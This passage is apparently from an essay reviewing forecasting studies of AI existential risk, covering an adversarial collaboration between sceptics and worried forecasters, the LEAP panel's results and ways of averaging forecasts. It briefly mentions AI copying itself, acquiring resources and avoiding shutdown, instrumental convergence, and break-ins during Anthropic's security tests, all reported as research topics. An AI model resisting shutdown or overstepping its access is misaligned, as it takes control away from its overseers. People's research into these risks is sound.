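In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried group.

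The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which makes it hard to blame their disagreement on ignorance or misunderstanding.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

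The researchers asked both sides to look for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

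An answer can matter a great deal to someone without changing the average much. The report gives the example of a hypothetical sceptic whose estimate is 1% and who sees a 20% chance of some warning sign by 2030. If the sign appears, her estimate will more than triple, to 3.4%, which is still far below 20%. If it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 0.4%.

Economic effects and most advances in AI's abilities were poor cruxes. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the others. They disagreed about these questions instead:

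- How soon will AI be far better than people at everything that matters? The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450.
- How often will AI develop goals that could lead to extinction?
- Would killing every human being remain difficult even for a very advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The two groups were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as AI halving the population or making people very unhappy. The sceptics gave these outcomes a combined 30% and the worried group gave 40%. Some sceptics disliked being called sceptics, and one thought the right policy was the same whether the risk was 1% or 25%. For a donor, this means that both groups see a danger, although a danger centuries away is a weaker reason to give money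 this year.

### The panel that keeps answering

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned a standing panel, called LEAP, of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the panel's ninth round, from May and June 2026. Both groups of specialists were more worried than the public about smaller disasters. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance that by 2050 an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median superforecaster said 70% and the public said 35%.

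The panel considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity under two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's next round of forecasts, which covered the benefits. These forecasts suggested that rapid AI progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

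Turning the table into a single forecast requires knowing how likely each world is, and the institute's first attempt to measure this went wrong. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. It then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The two are different, because a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected both its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

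### Two ways to average the experts

A reader who trusts two groups equally might combine their forecasts, and the result depends on the method. The arithmetic mean of the tournament's median extinction forecasts, 3% and 0.38%, is about 1.7%.

She could take the geometric mean of the odds instead. A probability of 3% corresponds to odds of about 0.0309 to one, and 0.38% to about 0.0038 to one. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.1%.

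The two methods differ more when the forecasts are further apart.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial collaboration: 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| The same, if the sceptics had said 0.012% | 10% | 0.5% |

Whether a sceptic says one in a thousand or one in ten thousand has little effect on the arithmetic mean but a large effect on the geometric mean. If even one forecaster says zero, the geometric mean is zero.

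The arithmetic mean makes sense if the reader thinks that only one group has understood the situation but can't tell which. If there is an even chance that the right figure is 20%, the risk can't be below 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same thing and tend to be wrong by some multiple. It also gives the same result whether the reader accounts for new evidence before or after averaging. If both groups accept evidence that quadruples the odds, the geometric mean of their odds quadruples too. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters unless the reader also changes how much she trusts each group.

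The donor in the last section preferred safety research to mosquito nets if the risk was above 0.25%. Both averages of the collaboration's figures, 1.7% and 10%, are above that, though the sceptics' own estimate is below it. The difference between the two averages would matter much more to a government deciding whether to spend 5% of national output than to the donor.

### Facts, priors or worldview?

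Severin Field tested whether some experts disagree because they don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had disagreed along similar lines in 2012.

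Field's result could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry go looking for them. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours learning the arguments and remained unworried. But the researchers had chosen these sceptics because they disagreed strongly, so a typical engineer who has never heard the arguments might be easier to persuade.

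Rosenberg and colleagues found that different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap between the two groups, and traced more of it to different priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction improbable. The worried group started from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a cleverer species arrived. No experiment can show which prior is the right one to start from.

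The groups also disagreed about how much weight to give theoretical arguments. The worried participants were more willing to rely on reasoning with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. In probability terms, they disagreed about likelihood ratios. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and thinks the theoretical case should multiply the odds by 1.2, which takes her to 0.12%. Someone who starts at 5% and multiplies the odds by five ends at 21%. If the sceptic kept her prior but multiplied the odds by five, she would reach only 0.5%. If she started at 5% but still multiplied the odds by 1.2, she would reach 6%. People rarely argue directly about the starting point, although it matters more than the likelihood ratio with these invented numbers.

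Both groups thought it would be especially informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. This may reflect conformity, or a reasonable guess that people they trust would change their minds only if they had learned something. In either case, one respected peer who changes sides may influence them more than arguments from the other side.

The sceptics named some observations that would shift their views, including demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests are closer to this than anything available in 2023, though they don't appear to have been attempts to gain power. The institute could ask the same 22 people the original question again, and ask which events since then had changed their answers.
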